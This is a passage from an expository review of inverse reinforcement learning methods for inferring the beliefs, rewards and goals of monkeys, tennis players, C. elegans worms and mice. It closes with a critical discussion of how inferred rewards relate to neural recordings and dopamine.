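In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys doing the task. From these recordings, they could decode the monkey's displacement from the hidden target, which the monkey had to work out for itself because nothing on the screen showed it. The decoded estimates predicted how well the monkey did on individual trials.

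Decoding the monkey's actual distance from the firefly is different from inferring the distance it believes remains, though the two distances will be similar on most trials. They differ most when the monkey makes a mistake. In the earlier example, the subject stops 44 cm past the firefly because it thinks it has arrived. Neural activity that represents its belief should then correspond to a distance of about zero, while activity that tracks its true position should correspond to 44 cm. Inverse rational control could supply the predicted belief for every moment of the trial, including how uncertain the monkey should be.

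Shahidi and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, studied a more natural form of foraging. Their monkeys moved freely between sources of reward while a wireless device recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. The monkeys decided when and where to forage according to whether their predictions of reward had come true. They based these predictions on past rewards and on their understanding that waiting longer improved their chances.

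Prefrontal activity represented the task-relevant variables in a small part of the space of possible activity patterns. This compressed representation predicted the monkeys' next choices as well as the full neural activity did, and better than the true values of the variables did. One explanation is that monkeys act on their own estimates of these variables, which differ from the true values as inverse rational control assumes. But prefrontal activity may also reflect the monkey's motivation or a choice it has already begun to make, and either would improve the prediction even if the monkey's estimates were accurate.

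To distinguish these explanations, researchers could infer a monkey's beliefs from its behaviour on some days and test whether they match the decoded variables on others. The decoded variables should match the inferred beliefs more closely than they match the true values, particularly when the monkey is wrong according to the inferred model. Researchers cannot tell from the neural data alone why the monkey's estimates are wrong, or how it weighs food against effort.

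### When beliefs, rewards and discounting can be told apart

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, using people's choices about things like cars and careers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews what choices can reveal about rewards, beliefs and the *discount factor*, which sets how much a reward loses value for each step of delay. Without further assumptions, choices cannot determine all three, because there are far more unknowns than measurements. In a task with ten states and three actions, knowing the policy perfectly provides only 20 independent numbers. The unknowns are 30 numbers for the rewards of every state and action, 270 for beliefs about where each action leads, and one for the discount factor.

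Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, an assumption called *rational expectations*. They can then estimate the true probabilities from data and use them as the beliefs. Inverse rational control drops this assumption and instead limits the number of unknowns. In the two-box task, ten numbers describe all the animal's beliefs, costs and randomness, and the same ten have to fit its choices across many combinations of colour, location and time. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring rewards and dynamics together is impossible in general but may be possible with a sufficiently restricted model. However, a wrong restriction can distort every estimate. If an animal thinks that food is more likely to appear in one box when the other is empty, but the model doesn't include that belief, the animal's visits will be attributed to some other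 belief or cost.

Experiments can provide information that a restricted model would otherwise have to assume. The two animals described earlier both opened the first box after two steps, one with false beliefs and a pressing cost of 0.3, the other with true beliefs and a cost of 0.2. If the experimenter halves the portion of food and both animals now value it at 0.5, the first needs to be more than 60% sure of finding food to justify a press, and the second more than 40%. Because their beliefs also rise at different rates, the first will wait seven steps and the second only four. Halving the portion distinguishes the animals because it changes the reward without changing how often food appears. Over a long experiment, the animals might learn the true rates, and any difference in their waiting times would then reflect only their costs.

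Discounting can be just as hard to separate from belief. Suppose that an animal sees food that it can reach in n steps. If it discounts by a factor δ per step and thinks that the food will vanish with probability h at each step, the food is now worth

(δ(1 − h))ⁿ

times its full value. An animal with δ = 0.99 and h = 0.05 has exactly the same value for this as one with δ = 0.95 and h = 0.01. The first is patient but thinks that food is easily lost, and the second is impatient but trusts the food to stay. They would make the same choices between nearer and more distant food. To tell them apart, the experimenter could lock the food in a transparent container, so that the animal could see that it would not vanish, and then vary the delay.

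Rawat and Rust describe two conditions under which the discount factor is easier to identify. If the agent's beliefs are correct and its rewards meet certain restrictions, its choices can determine the discount factor. Observing agents with different planning horizons can also identify both rewards and discounting. For example, an agent on its last step has no future to discount, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. Once the observer knows those rewards, the choices of an agent with more steps left show how it weighs the future.

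The opposite approach is to choose a situation where the reward is already known and infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust use the tennis serve as an example. A professional presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The player chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body, and the best choice depends on the chance of winning after each.

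Suppose a server goes left on 60% of serves and right on 40%, choosing by a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1, where winning is worth 1. The difference in value between the two directions is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.04, so the server behaves as if serving left raised the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If match records show that serving left lowers it by 3 points, the server seems to have a false belief. A different temperature would change the size of the inferred advantage but not which side it favours.

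Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) carried out a much fuller version of this analysis in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, using an online database of professional matches. Their model distinguishes 324 situations by the score and the directions of the last two first serves, because a player may do better by repeating a serve. Estimating everything separately would have required 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. They reduced this to 44. Twelve describe the server's choices, and 32 describe the chances of a good serve and of winning the point.

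For most of the elite players, the chance of winning the game differed between serve directions, whereas it should have been the same for every direction if both server and receiver were playing well. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic did not adapt. Small mistakes on each point can add up to a large loss, because a change in the chance of winning each point can produce a larger change in the chance of winning the game. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games.

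To find out why the players served suboptimally, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models that differed in how far ahead the server looks. In the first, the server considers only the current serve. This model was ruled out for most players because they served differently on first and second serves, which makes sense only if they take account of having a second chance. In the second, the server plans for the whole game. This model could fit the choices only by assuming that players were much too pessimistic about their chances, and it was nearly always rejected. In the third, which usually fitted best, the server tries to win the current point.

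The comparison shows that an inferred belief depends on the assumed horizon, even when the reward is known. An analyst who considered only the longest-horizon model would have concluded that the players were pessimists. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, avoids comparing horizons by treating each point as a separate problem, with a reward of 1 for winning it and −1 for losing. The findings for professionals suggest this simplification is reasonable.

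Looking only one point ahead barely reduced the professionals' chances of winning, because winning the current point nearly always helps to win the game. With accurate beliefs, players who planned this way would have done almost as well as with the best strategy. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the lost wins to players' false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and little to poor planning. Researchers use inverse rational control to look for the same pattern in animals, and here it appears in people with years of practice and strong incentives.

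The conclusion depends on the assumed reward being right. A player might save energy for later games or avoid a serve that hurts an injured shoulder, and either would appear in the model as a belief that the serve was less effective. Players also have a reason to be unpredictable, because a receiver would eventually learn to anticipate a server who always chose the best direction. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues advised players against using the calculated optimal strategy. They also calculated strategies that mix directions and are harder to detect, and these still won significantly more often than the players' own. The need to be unpredictable therefore probably does not explain all of the lost wins, although a player who expected a receiver to adapt very quickly might have good reason to serve as the professionals do.

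## Worms on a temperature gradient: objectives and the neurons behind them

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers can kill one type of neuron and see how the worm's behaviour changes, so they can test an inferred strategy by intervening in the nervous system as well as by recording from it.

Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food crawl towards 20°C when placed on a plate that has no food and is warmer at one end. Worms that have starved at 20°C avoid that temperature. A worm can't sense the temperature across the whole plate at once, so it has to rely on what it senses as it moves. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tried to infer what fed and starved worms were each pursuing, and how.

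### Drift and control

Their method uses a class of decision problems that Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, called linearly solvable. The agent chooses the probabilities of its next states directly, instead of picking from a list of actions as in most models. Without control it would follow its *passive dynamics*, the probabilities of drifting from each state to the next. It can change these probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the logarithm of the ratio of chosen to passive probability, averaged over next states using the chosen probabilities.

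Todorov illustrates this with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving it alone costs 0.5 on average, and forcing it to land tails has a control cost of 0.69. The best choice is to bias it so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

In general, the best probability of moving from state s to state s' is proportional to

p(s'|s) exp(v(s'))

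where p is the passive probability and v is the value function. Todorov calls exp(v) the *desirability* of a state. Suppose that a worm is in the middle of three temperature bands, and that the desirabilities of the cool, middle and warm bands are 1, 2 and 4.

| | Cool | Middle | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive probability | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Passive probability times desirability | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
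| Probability under control | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An observer can run this backwards. Dividing the observed probabilities by the passive ones gives numbers in the ratio 1:2:4, and their logarithms give values of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, up to a constant. The reward then follows from

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s'|s) exp(v(s'))

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For the middle band this is log 2 − log 2.25, or −0.12. If a drifting worm in either outer band stays there 75% of the time and otherwise returns to the middle, the rewards are −0.22 for the cool band and 0.13 for the warm one. The middle band is hardly more rewarding than the cool one, but it has a much higher value because the warm band is one step away.

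Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, turned this into an estimation method. It searches for the value function that makes the recorded moves most probable, and it cannot get stuck in a local optimum. It never has to solve the agent's problem, whereas inverse rational control solves it for every set of candidate parameters. The answer is unique apart from the constant. Potential shaping cannot create alternatives, because the reward may depend only on the current state and the penalty on control is fixed. But this uniqueness comes from assumptions, including the passive dynamics, which the experimenter has to supply.

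### What fed worms prefer

Yamaguchi and colleagues placed 80 to 150 worms, all raised at 20°C, at the centre of a plate and tracked each one for 60 minutes. The plate's temperature ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, so that fed worms would have reason to move up the gradient, stay near the middle or move down, respectively.

The experimenters described a worm's state by its temperature and how fast that temperature was changing. They included the rate because earlier work had shown that AFD, a pair of temperature-sensing neurons in the head, responds to it. For the passive dynamics, they assumed that a worm keeps warming or cooling at its current rate, with some random variation. They divided the possible states into a grid and estimated a value for each cell, penalising differences between neighbouring cells.

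For fed worms, desirability peaked at 20°C with no change in temperature. Away from the peak, a diagonal band showed that warming was desirable below 20°C and cooling was desirable above it, a pattern Yamaguchi and colleagues call *directed migration*. A horizontal band showed that keeping the temperature constant was desirable at any temperature. They call this *isothermal migration*, and it matches the long-known tendency of worms to crawl along lines of equal temperature. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that worms use directed migration to exploit the learned link between 20°C and food, and isothermal migration to explore for food elsewhere, but they did not test this.

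When they simulated worms with the inferred values, starting at 15, 20 and 25°C, most ended up near 20°C. To test whether the worms' behaviour also depended on the rate of temperature change, they split the data into nine parts, fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. The model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted movements better than a model with temperature alone (p = 0.0002).

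Some of that advantage may not come from preference. A worm that is warming now will probably still be warming a moment later, so the rate of change helps to predict the behaviour of even a worm with no goal. A more specific test would include the rate in the passive dynamics of both models but in the value function of only one.

### Starved worms and missing neurons

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on starved worms and on three strains in which a genetic modification kills one type of sensory neuron.

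| Worms | Where they went | Inferred desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, all neurons intact | Towards 20°C | Peak at 20°C, with diagonal and horizontal bands |
| Fed, without ASI | Towards 20°C | Much the same |
| Fed, without AWC | Towards 20°C | Much the same |
| Fed, without AFD | Towards the cold | Rises as temperature falls, with no dependence on the rate of change |
| Starved, all neurons intact | Spread out, mainly in the cooler region | Lower at 20°C than nearby, with a horizontal band but no diagonal one |

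Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that starved worms escape using temperature alone. This can be true only of how they leave 20°C, because the horizontal band represents a preference about how fast temperature changes.

The results for the three strains fit other research on these neurons. According to the review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, AFD is the main temperature sensor for this behaviour, AWC and ASI have minor roles, and worms without AFD do not follow lines of equal temperature.

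Losing a sensor can change an animal's policy without changing its goal, so worms without AFD may not want to be cold, even though their inferred value function, taken literally, implies that they do. For example, a worm that wants to be at 20°C might spend equal time at 18°C and 22°C. With its sensors intact, it can head for warmth at 18°C and for cold at 22°C. If it can no longer tell the two temperatures apart, it has to behave the same way at both, and a plot of its movements against the true temperature will show no preference for 20°C. Because the method assumes that the worm knows its own state, it can represent a missing sensor only as a change in value.

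An earlier experiment suggests why the worms went to the cold. Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, used a laser to cut AFD's sensory branches, then repeatedly warmed and cooled individual swimming worms by one degree. Intact worms changed direction more often during warming than during cooling, which would take them towards the cold on a gradient. This bias was strong when the water was above the temperature they had grown up at and slight when it was below. After the operation, worms had a weak bias towards the cold in both cases, so they still responded to warming and cooling but no longer adjusted the response to the temperature itself. On a plate, such a worm would drift to the cold end even if it had the same goal as before.

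Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred almost the opposite, that worms without AFD use temperature and ignore its rate of change. The experiments differed in many ways, including whether the worms swam or crawled. The inverse method also did not capture sharp turns. The bias that Chung and colleagues measured works through changes of direction, so the method could have recorded the resulting movement toward the cold as a preference for low temperatures.

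A better test of the goal would start from the reward inferred from intact worms. An experimenter could compute the best policy under that reward for an agent that cannot sense what AFD detects, then compare that policy with the behaviour of worms without AFD. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a learned reward can be reused when the dynamics change, whereas a value function may not carry over. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, propose a similar approach for neural circuits, which infers a reward from a network's activity and then predicts how the network should adapt if its structure changes. Worms without AFD could still depart from the predicted policy even if their goal is unchanged, because they may not find the best policy for their remaining sensors.

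*Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons* reports that starvation alters temperature sensing and suppresses the avoidance of harmful heat. If it also alters sensing at milder temperatures, some of the difference in behaviour between fed and starved worms could come from what they sense rather than what they want.

### Drift and smoothing as assumptions

In the three-band example, the observer divided the worm's movements by its passive dynamics, so an error in the assumed dynamics changes the inferred values. If the observer wrongly assumes that a drifting worm is equally likely to enter each band, the same movements give values of 0, 1.39 and 1.39, and the middle band looks as good as the warm one. But if a drifting worm would enter the bands with probabilities 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44, the worm has no preference among them.

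The inferred value function also depends on how much random variation the observer assumes. When the passive variation follows a bell curve, control shifts the average next state by the variance times the slope of the value function. An observer who doubles the assumed standard deviation will therefore infer a slope a quarter as steep from the same shift. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the standard deviations that best predicted the worms' behaviour, rather than measuring them in worms with no temperature to respond to.

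The passive model also leaves out how a worm's movement limits its rate of temperature change. A worm crawling straight up the gradient warms by about 0.01°C per second and can't warm much faster, and random changes of direction bring the rate back towards zero. In the model, the rate can drift without limit. A worm that ignored temperature could therefore seem to prefer keeping it constant, which is the preference the horizontal band shows.

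Two results count against this explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues scrambled the temperature records while preserving how quickly they fluctuated, and none of the 1,000 scrambled datasets produced bands as strong as those in the real data. Worms without AFD also change direction at random, yet they had no horizontal band. A useful further control would be to track worms on a plate of uniform temperature, assign each position the temperature it would have had on the gradient, and run the same analysis.

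In tests on artificial data, the smoothness penalty cut the squared error by 88%. Without it, the estimates for rarely visited states would have been very unstable. But the penalty also favours gradual preferences over abrupt ones. It is four times as large when value rises by 1 between two neighbouring cells as when the same rise is spread over four steps.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that fed worms use something like *proportional-derivative control*, in which the preferred rate of warming changes gradually with distance from 20°C. Their main alternative was *bang-bang control*, which switches abruptly from favouring warming to favouring cooling. Smoothing could make bang-bang control look like proportional-derivative control. Simulating worms that use bang-bang control and analysing their behaviour with the same penalty would show how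 serious the problem is.

### Why the method missed sharp turns

Worms alternate between long runs, during which their direction changes slightly, and sudden sharp turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relationship between the inferred desirability and the rate of sharp turns. They attribute this to runs supplying far more data points than turns, so that the fit mostly reflects gradual steering.

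The bell-shaped passive model makes this worse. A worm stops to make a sharp turn, so its rate of warming might fall from 0.01°C per second to zero in one time step. Suppose this drop is six standard deviations of the passive variation. Drift alone would then make stopping about 65 million times less likely than carrying on. To make it 5% as likely, the value of standing still would have to be 15 higher than the value of carrying on. If value rose evenly between the two rates, the other worms would stop warming within two or three steps, and there would be no long runs. The method doesn't require a bell curve, so passive dynamics with occasional large changes might work better.

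Later research suggests that temperature and its rate of change also leave out part of the worm's state. Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025), in *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, recorded worms on salt and odour gradients and found that they switched between a state with mostly gradual steering, lasting 8.1 seconds on average, and one with frequent sharp turns, lasting 4.6 seconds. Falling concentrations made worms more likely to enter the turning state, and rising ones made them more likely to leave it. A model with these two states predicted new data much better than one without them. If worms also switch states on temperature gradients, two worms experiencing the same temperature and rate of change could behave quite differently, and a value function based on those two variables would average over this difference.

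Chen and colleagues modelled the worm's policy but did not infer a reward from it, which is typical of recent work on worms. Researchers have gone further with reward inference in mice. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021), in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, modelled the neural circuit instead. They ran 200 searches for connection strengths that would make the simulated circuit steer like a real worm, and found eight quite different sets that did. In all eight, the simulated worm's path became straighter as it warmed and more curved as it cooled. That was enough to take simulated worms towards warmth even when they curved left or right at random. So a worm can behave as if it valued warming without comparing the value of one direction with another.

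### Where the preferred temperature is stored

Recordings from AFD suggest that killing it removes more than a sensor. Díaz García, Beagan and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Dependent Gain Modulation Drives Thermosensory Responses in Behavior*, measured calcium in the neuron while worms moved freely. AFD's activity reflected temperature changes accumulated over tens of seconds, with older changes counting for progressively less. The neuron also responded more strongly to a given change near the temperature the worm had learned to prefer.

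This amplification lets a neuron that responds to changes carry information about an absolute goal. A simulation based on this amplification predicted how worms would navigate under different conditions. The inferred preference for 20°C may therefore come partly from the temperature range in which AFD is most sensitive. If so, killing AFD would remove both the worm's main temperature sensor and part of its record of the goal. If an experimenter could shift that range to 17°C without retraining the worm, they could test whether the preferred temperature shifts with it.

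## Mice and rats: changing objectives and dopamine

Researchers who tested worms on a temperature gradient had a good idea of the worms' goal in advance, because they knew the temperature at which the worms had been fed. No experimenter sets a goal for a freely exploring mouse, and its goals can change within minutes as it drinks, tires or becomes curious. A method that assumes one fixed reward will blend goals that the mouse pursued at different times.

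Most research on this problem uses the same dataset. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues let ten thirsty mice explore a labyrinth for seven hours in darkness. The labyrinth branches like a tree from an entrance at its centre, with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, 127 locations in all. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Reaching it takes six correct turns, so a mouse that turned left or right at random would get there on one trip in 64. Within the first hour, the mice were taking the shortest route. Ten other mice, which were not thirsty, explored the same labyrinth without a water port.

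A fixed reward for each location cannot explain even a simple trip to the water port and back. At every junction on the route, the mouse turns towards the port on its way in and towards the entrance on its way out. A policy that depends only on location must give the same probabilities on both passes, so at best it gives each of the two moves a probability of 50%. To do better, a model needs rewards that change or some memory of what the mouse has done.

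### Maximum-entropy inference

The labyrinth studies build on *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that an animal maximises its future reward plus the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The softmax rule is the best policy for this objective. Suppose a mouse at a junction can turn towards the water, turn the other way or go back, and that these options are worth 2, 1 and 0. The softmax rule gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The average value of the mouse's choice is 1.58 and the entropy adds 0.83, for a total of 2.41. This is higher than the 2 it would get by always turning towards the water.

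To infer the rewards, the experimenter starts with a guess, computes the softmax policy and compares how often the model and the mouse visit each location. If the mouse visits a location more often than the model, the experimenter raises the reward there, and repeats the process until the frequencies match. The result is the most random policy that would produce those visits, so it adds no regularities beyond those needed to match the data.

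### Gradual change and sudden switches

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, extended this method to rewards that change smoothly. In their model, the reward for being at location s at time t is

α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

where each u is a *goal map*, a fixed set of rewards for all the locations, and each α is a weight that drifts over time. The model penalises large changes in the weights from one second to the next, because thirst and fatigue should change slowly compared with individual decisions. It also needs far fewer numbers. For a trip of 20 seconds, a separate reward for every location and second would take 2,540 numbers, whereas two maps and their weights take 294.

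The weights depend on the time since a trip began, so the trips have to be alike. Ashwood and colleagues used clustering to select 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the rest. They found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance. The weight on the water map started high and then fell, and after about six seconds the entrance became the most rewarding place.

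Ashwood and colleagues attribute this change to satiation and fatigue. But a mouse that moves one location per second also takes about six seconds to reach the port, so the change may mark when it drank. If each mouse switched goals abruptly but at a slightly different time, the average over many trips would still change gradually.

Other methods assume that the animal's goals switch abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) gives the animal a small set of goals, each with its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of history in a method called SWIRL. First, the chance of a switch also depends on the mouse's location, since a mouse at the water port has probably just drunk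 and is likely to want something else. Second, the reward for being at a location depends on where the mouse was one step earlier, since arriving at the port can bring water but staying there for the next 90 seconds can't.

Ke and colleagues first simulated an agent on a five-by-five grid that was rewarded with water only once per visit. Of the versions of the model they tried, only the one with both kinds of history recovered the rewards accurately. They then divided the recordings of real mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps, without having to select similar trips, and fitted the model to 80% of the sequences. It found three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In the test sequences, visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment and visits to the entrance near the end of a home segment, although the model had no information about where either was.

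SWIRL has to treat every combination of current and previous locations as a separate state, which makes 16,129 states for a history of two locations and over two million for three. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced this fixed-length history with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of everything the animal has done so far. Their method, PRISM, uses the summary to estimate the probability that the animal is pursuing each goal. In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier, and PRISM's estimates changed sharply after repeated hits.

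On the labyrinth data, PRISM also found water, home and explore intentions. Its average log-likelihood on test data was −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms, the mouse's actual moves had a typical probability of 52% under PRISM and 48% under SWIRL.

Some of this advantage may arise because the network that estimates the current goal in PRISM receives the mouse's current action as an input, which a forecast would not have. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to be seeking water or going home, and turns left 90% of the time when seeking water and 10% when going home. A forecast would give a left turn a probability of 50%. But a network that has already received the left turn can infer that the mouse is seeking water, and the model then gives the turn a probability of up to 90%. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid changes of goal, which should limit this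 effect. A fairer comparison would give the network only the earlier actions.

### Choosing the number of goals

Researchers usually add goals until the model's predictions on test data stop improving. Ashwood and colleagues stopped at two maps for the thirsty mice because a third repeated the water map. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes and found that three fitted best. PRISM's predictions kept improving up to six, the most Sheng and colleagues tried. The last column of the table gives their scores as probabilities, again assuming natural logarithms.

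| Number of intentions in PRISM | Test log-likelihood | Typical probability of the mouse's actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions because the improvement slows after that, the labyrinth has only two obvious goals (with exploration as a third), and three allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. They also argue that extra intentions break behaviour into fragments that nobody can name. These are sensible reasons for choosing a readable model, but they are not evidence that mice have three goals. If the network benefits from receiving the current action, the score would also tend to rise with the number of intentions, because the network could choose among more policies after seeing the action.

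The number also depends on which data the researchers keep. Ashwood and colleagues found no explore map for the thirsty mice, but Ke and colleagues found an explore mode in the same mice, probably because Ashwood and colleagues had selected trips that were similar to each other, which would have left out most of the wandering.

The explore mode is hard to interpret. SWIRL's map for it gives high rewards to places other than the entrance. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change behaviour, so this map is nearly equivalent to penalising only the entrance. A softmax agent with such a reward would wander largely at random, without any curiosity. A curious mouse should prefer places it has not visited recently, and testing for that requires a model with a longer memory. Ke and colleagues found that histories of three or four locations predicted moves better than histories of two,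 although the inferred modes hardly changed.

Whether the mouse's goal changes depends partly on how "goal" is defined. A mouse with one permanent objective, such as avoiding both thirst and danger, would also go to the water and then return home. If the experimenter could measure the mouse's thirst and include it in the state, a single reward function might explain both halves of the trip. As with the monkeys that seemed to alternate between two ways of balancing a cursor, a model that includes switches can fit well even if the animal follows one policy throughout.

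### Goals or motifs

Neuroscientists more often describe free behaviour without inferring goals. Their software divides a recording into short *syllables*, such as grooming or sniffing, and learns which syllables tend to follow which. Ke and colleagues point out that a standard model of this kind is equivalent to a version of SWIRL that learns each mode's policy directly, without inferring a reward.

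Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, replace syllables with *motifs*, patterns of movement that can be active at the same time in different proportions. For example, a mouse that grooms its side may combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. In the labyrinth, a motif might be a tendency to move towards a particular branch. Wang and colleagues used SWIRL's division into water, home and explore segments and showed that combinations of motifs could reproduce the main features of SWIRL's reward maps. They started from segments defined by goals and compared reward maps, not predictions of held-out moves, so the result does not show whether motifs alone would predict the mice's moves as well.

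Wang and colleagues also applied the method to freely moving mice, whose body positions a camera had recorded 30 times a second. A human observer had labelled each frame as one of six behaviours. A small neural network predicted these labels from the motif weights with 96% accuracy, but with only 62% accuracy when they converted the weights into discrete states with smooth transitions. Much of this gap may arise because they assigned individual frames at random to training and test sets, so most test frames had near neighbours in the training set with almost the same weights and usually the same label. Their method also distinguished real movements from mismatched ones better than a leading syllable model did, but it first fitted the motif weights to the test recording itself, so this was not a pure forecast either.

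PRISM infers a separate reward for each action at each location. Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) used the same solver for a rat experiment in *NeuRL*, and noted that its rewards can reproduce any observed policy exactly. Three such rewards are therefore no more restrictive than three tables of how often the mouse takes each action at each location. Replacing the rewards with these tables would leave PRISM's predictions unchanged, so its likelihood cannot be evidence that mice have goals.

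SWIRL's rewards are similarly flexible, because a reward that depends on the current and previous locations is in effect a reward for each possible move. Ke and colleagues conclude from the better fit that mice take at least two locations into account. The improvement may instead come from the extra freedom to fit any pattern of turns.

This freedom also makes the details of the reward maps hard to interpret. In the explore mode, SWIRL's map assigns a reward of 0.7 to arriving at the port, 1.0 to leaving it and 0.4 to staying. Ke and colleagues explain the high reward for leaving by the 90-second rule. But a mouse that arrives at the port must later leave it, so moving 0.3 of the reward from leaving to arriving would be potential shaping (with a small correction for discounting) and would not change behaviour. Moving 0.7 would not change behaviour either, but it would make leaving less rewarding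 than staying.

Models that assume an animal has goals should predict its behaviour better than models that don't when the goals are simpler than the behaviour. A model with one reward at the port predicts which way a thirsty mouse will turn at all 63 junctions, including ones it has rarely visited, whereas a table of past turns contains almost no information about the rarely visited ones. Researchers could test this by fitting the models without any visits to one branch of the labyrinth and then predicting the mouse's moves there. The goal maps of Ashwood and colleagues would suit this test because they have only one reward per location. So far, those maps have outperformed a random policy and models with a fixed reward, but these comparisons did not include a model with changing policies and no goals.

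### Inferred rewards and dopamine

Researchers can check inferred rewards against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used data that Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues had collected from mice wandering an empty arena. A depth camera recorded the mice's behaviour while the experimenters measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps to select actions. Software divided the behaviour into syllables. Markowitz and colleagues had already shown that a simulated agent rewarded with the measured dopamine moved between syllables much as the mice did. This suggested that an inverse method applied to the mice's behaviour should recover rewards that resemble dopamine.

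Wu and colleagues analysed 159 sequences, treating the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. Dopamine varied even when the mouse repeated the same transition, so they inferred a distribution of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number.

Ordinary methods look for rewards under which the animal's behaviour does at least as well on average as the alternatives. Wu and colleagues compare whole distributions of total reward. Suppose the animal's behaviour always earns 1, while an alternative earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The averages are the same, but the alternative has a 50% chance of earning more than 1 and the animal's behaviour has none. The method adds up such gaps over every level of total reward, which gives 0.5 here, and adjusts the reward distributions to shrink the sum. It also assumes an attitude to risk, which in the standard setting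 means that the agent judges a policy by the worst 5% of its outcomes.

This assumption affects what the method infers. In one simulation, a cautious agent chose between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable one in nine trials out of ten, and the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was variable. But an agent that cared only about average reward would make the same choices if the other goal's reward were lower on average. The experimenter can therefore infer variability from the choices only by already knowing that the agent avoids risk.

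For the mice, Wu and colleagues compared their method with two others. One infers a single reward for each transition, and the other is a Bayesian method that infers a distribution but matches only average outcomes. They tested both distribution-based methods with symmetric and skewed distributions. Their own method with skewed distributions matched dopamine best, with a correlation of about 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine. Its distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than the Bayesian ones did.

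A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred rewards account for only about 9% of the variance in average dopamine, though that is interesting for a method that uses no neural data. The match in shape is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues chose skewed distributions after earlier research had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so that choice explains some of the resemblance.

Even a much higher correlation would be hard to interpret, because neuroscientists often understand dopamine as a *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better things have turned out than expected. If V is the value function, the prediction error for moving from state s to state s' is

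r + γV(s') − V(s)

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and is always followed by a drop of water worth 1. When an experienced mouse hears the tone, the reward is 0 but the prediction error is about 1, because the mouse did not expect the tone. When the water arrives, the reward is 1 but the prediction error is about 0. A dopamine signal that represented prediction error would therefore be high at the tone and low at the water, the opposite of the reward.

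The formula has the form of potential shaping, with V as the potential, so an agent rewarded with these prediction errors would behave the same way as one given the rewards themselves. The simulation by Markowitz and colleagues is compatible with either reading of dopamine. Wu and colleagues also say that their method finds one reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, not the only one.

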